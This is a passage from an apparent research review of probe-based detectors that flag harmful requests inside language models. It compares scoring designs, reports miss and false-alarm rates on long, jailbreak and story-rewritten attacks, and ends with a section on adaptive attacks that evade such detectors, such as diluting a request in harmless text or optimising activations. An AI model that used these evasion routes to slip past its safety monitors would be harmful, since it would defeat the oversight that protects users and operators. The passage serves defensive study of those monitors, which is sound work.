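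| 1,000 tokens | −0.94 | 1.14 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.99 | −0.69 | 5 | 5 |

The plain average misses the harmful stretch at every prompt length. The attention-weighted average catches it until there are so many ordinary tokens that their combined weight exceeds that of the harmful stretch, though each has little weight. At 10,000 tokens, the ordinary tokens have a total weight of 9,990, compared with 550 for the harmful stretch. Length doesn't affect the maximum designs in this example.

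Detectors that use the highest token score have the opposite problem, because they raise more false alarms as prompts get longer. If each token of harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, such a detector would wrongly flag about 0.03% of 300-token prompts but 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Averaging scores over a window helps because a single high score is combined with the lower scores around it. With equal weights, a token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4, which doesn't trigger the detector. But if the detector gives that token a weight of 55 and the others a weight of 1, the average is 4.16 and the detector wrongly flags the prompt.

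### Error rates on long and adversarial prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their detectors only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The long attacks placed a harmful request before, after or within the code. The table also covers known jailbreak techniques, including appended suffixes, and short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

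| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
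| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The attention-weighted average missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, as we would expect from the example. Training it on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The ten-token window did nearly as well without that training.

It is easy to lower a detector's miss rate by accepting more false alarms. When the team trained an attention-weighted detector and then based its decisions on the highest token score, it missed none of the long attacks and only 4% of the story attacks. It also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, which would make it useless in a public service.

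Reading every position helped much less against the story attacks. The window detector missed 42.5% of them, barely fewer than the plain average did. The rewriting probably changes how harmful the request looks at every position. Dilution is not the main difficulty, because these prompts are short. Kramár and colleagues lowered the overall error rate by sending the 8% of prompts the detector was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

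The results show that averaging can lose a short request in a long prompt. None of these detectors reads only the last token, so the results don't show whether the last token of a million-token prompt still holds evidence of a request made near the middle.

### Several windows instead of one

Harmless discussions of biology or chemistry often contain the same words as harmful requests, so a single high-scoring window of text can be misleading. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the average score of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. They also penalised uneven window scores in harmless training texts.

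Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single extreme token can raise sixteen windows at once, and eight high windows may not be eight separate pieces of evidence. But each window weights its tokens equally, so that token would need a very high score to outweigh its neighbours. The design therefore mostly favours evidence that continues over a passage.

He, Sel and colleagues tested detectors on requests about chemical weapons with Llama-3.1-8B, using a score that emphasises performance at low false-alarm rates. Google DeepMind's ten-token design scored 70.1, an earlier detector with 16-token windows scored 78.9, and the new detector scored 81.7. The 2.8-point gap between the last two is about the same size as the new detector's standard deviation across training runs, which was 2.6. On a broader set of texts averaging about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the new detector improved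 on the earlier one by at most 1.1 points across three models.

What the detectors read at each position had a larger effect. On the chemical-weapons texts, detectors that read the MLP updates scored 7 to 12 points higher than those that read the hidden states at the same positions. A comparison between last-token and many-token detectors should therefore keep what is read at each position the same.

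Detectors of this kind can also run while a model writes. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked detector readings token by token in reasoning models and found that averages and maxima were stable, while readings from the latest token alone were not. Some of that stability is expected, because one new token barely changes a long average and changes a maximum only if its reading is higher than all the earlier ones. A stable reading is easier to use as an alarm trigger, but it can still be consistently wrong.

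### When the attacker knows the detector

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) reported in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that inputs optimised against a known detector can defeat both last-token and many-token detectors. Kramár and colleagues say that their newer techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Their story attacks were a weaker test, because Gemini rewrote each request once, without feedback from the detector.

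He, Sel and colleagues did not fully test attackers who optimise against their detector. They suggest that such an attacker could surround a request with harmless text to break up the evidence, or choose wording that keeps the scores low throughout. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that their detector is harder to evade because an attacker has to disguise several features of the layer sequence at once. But all seven features come from the same token, and an attacker with the model's weights can optimise against them together. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that such an attack might succeed and leave training against it to future work.
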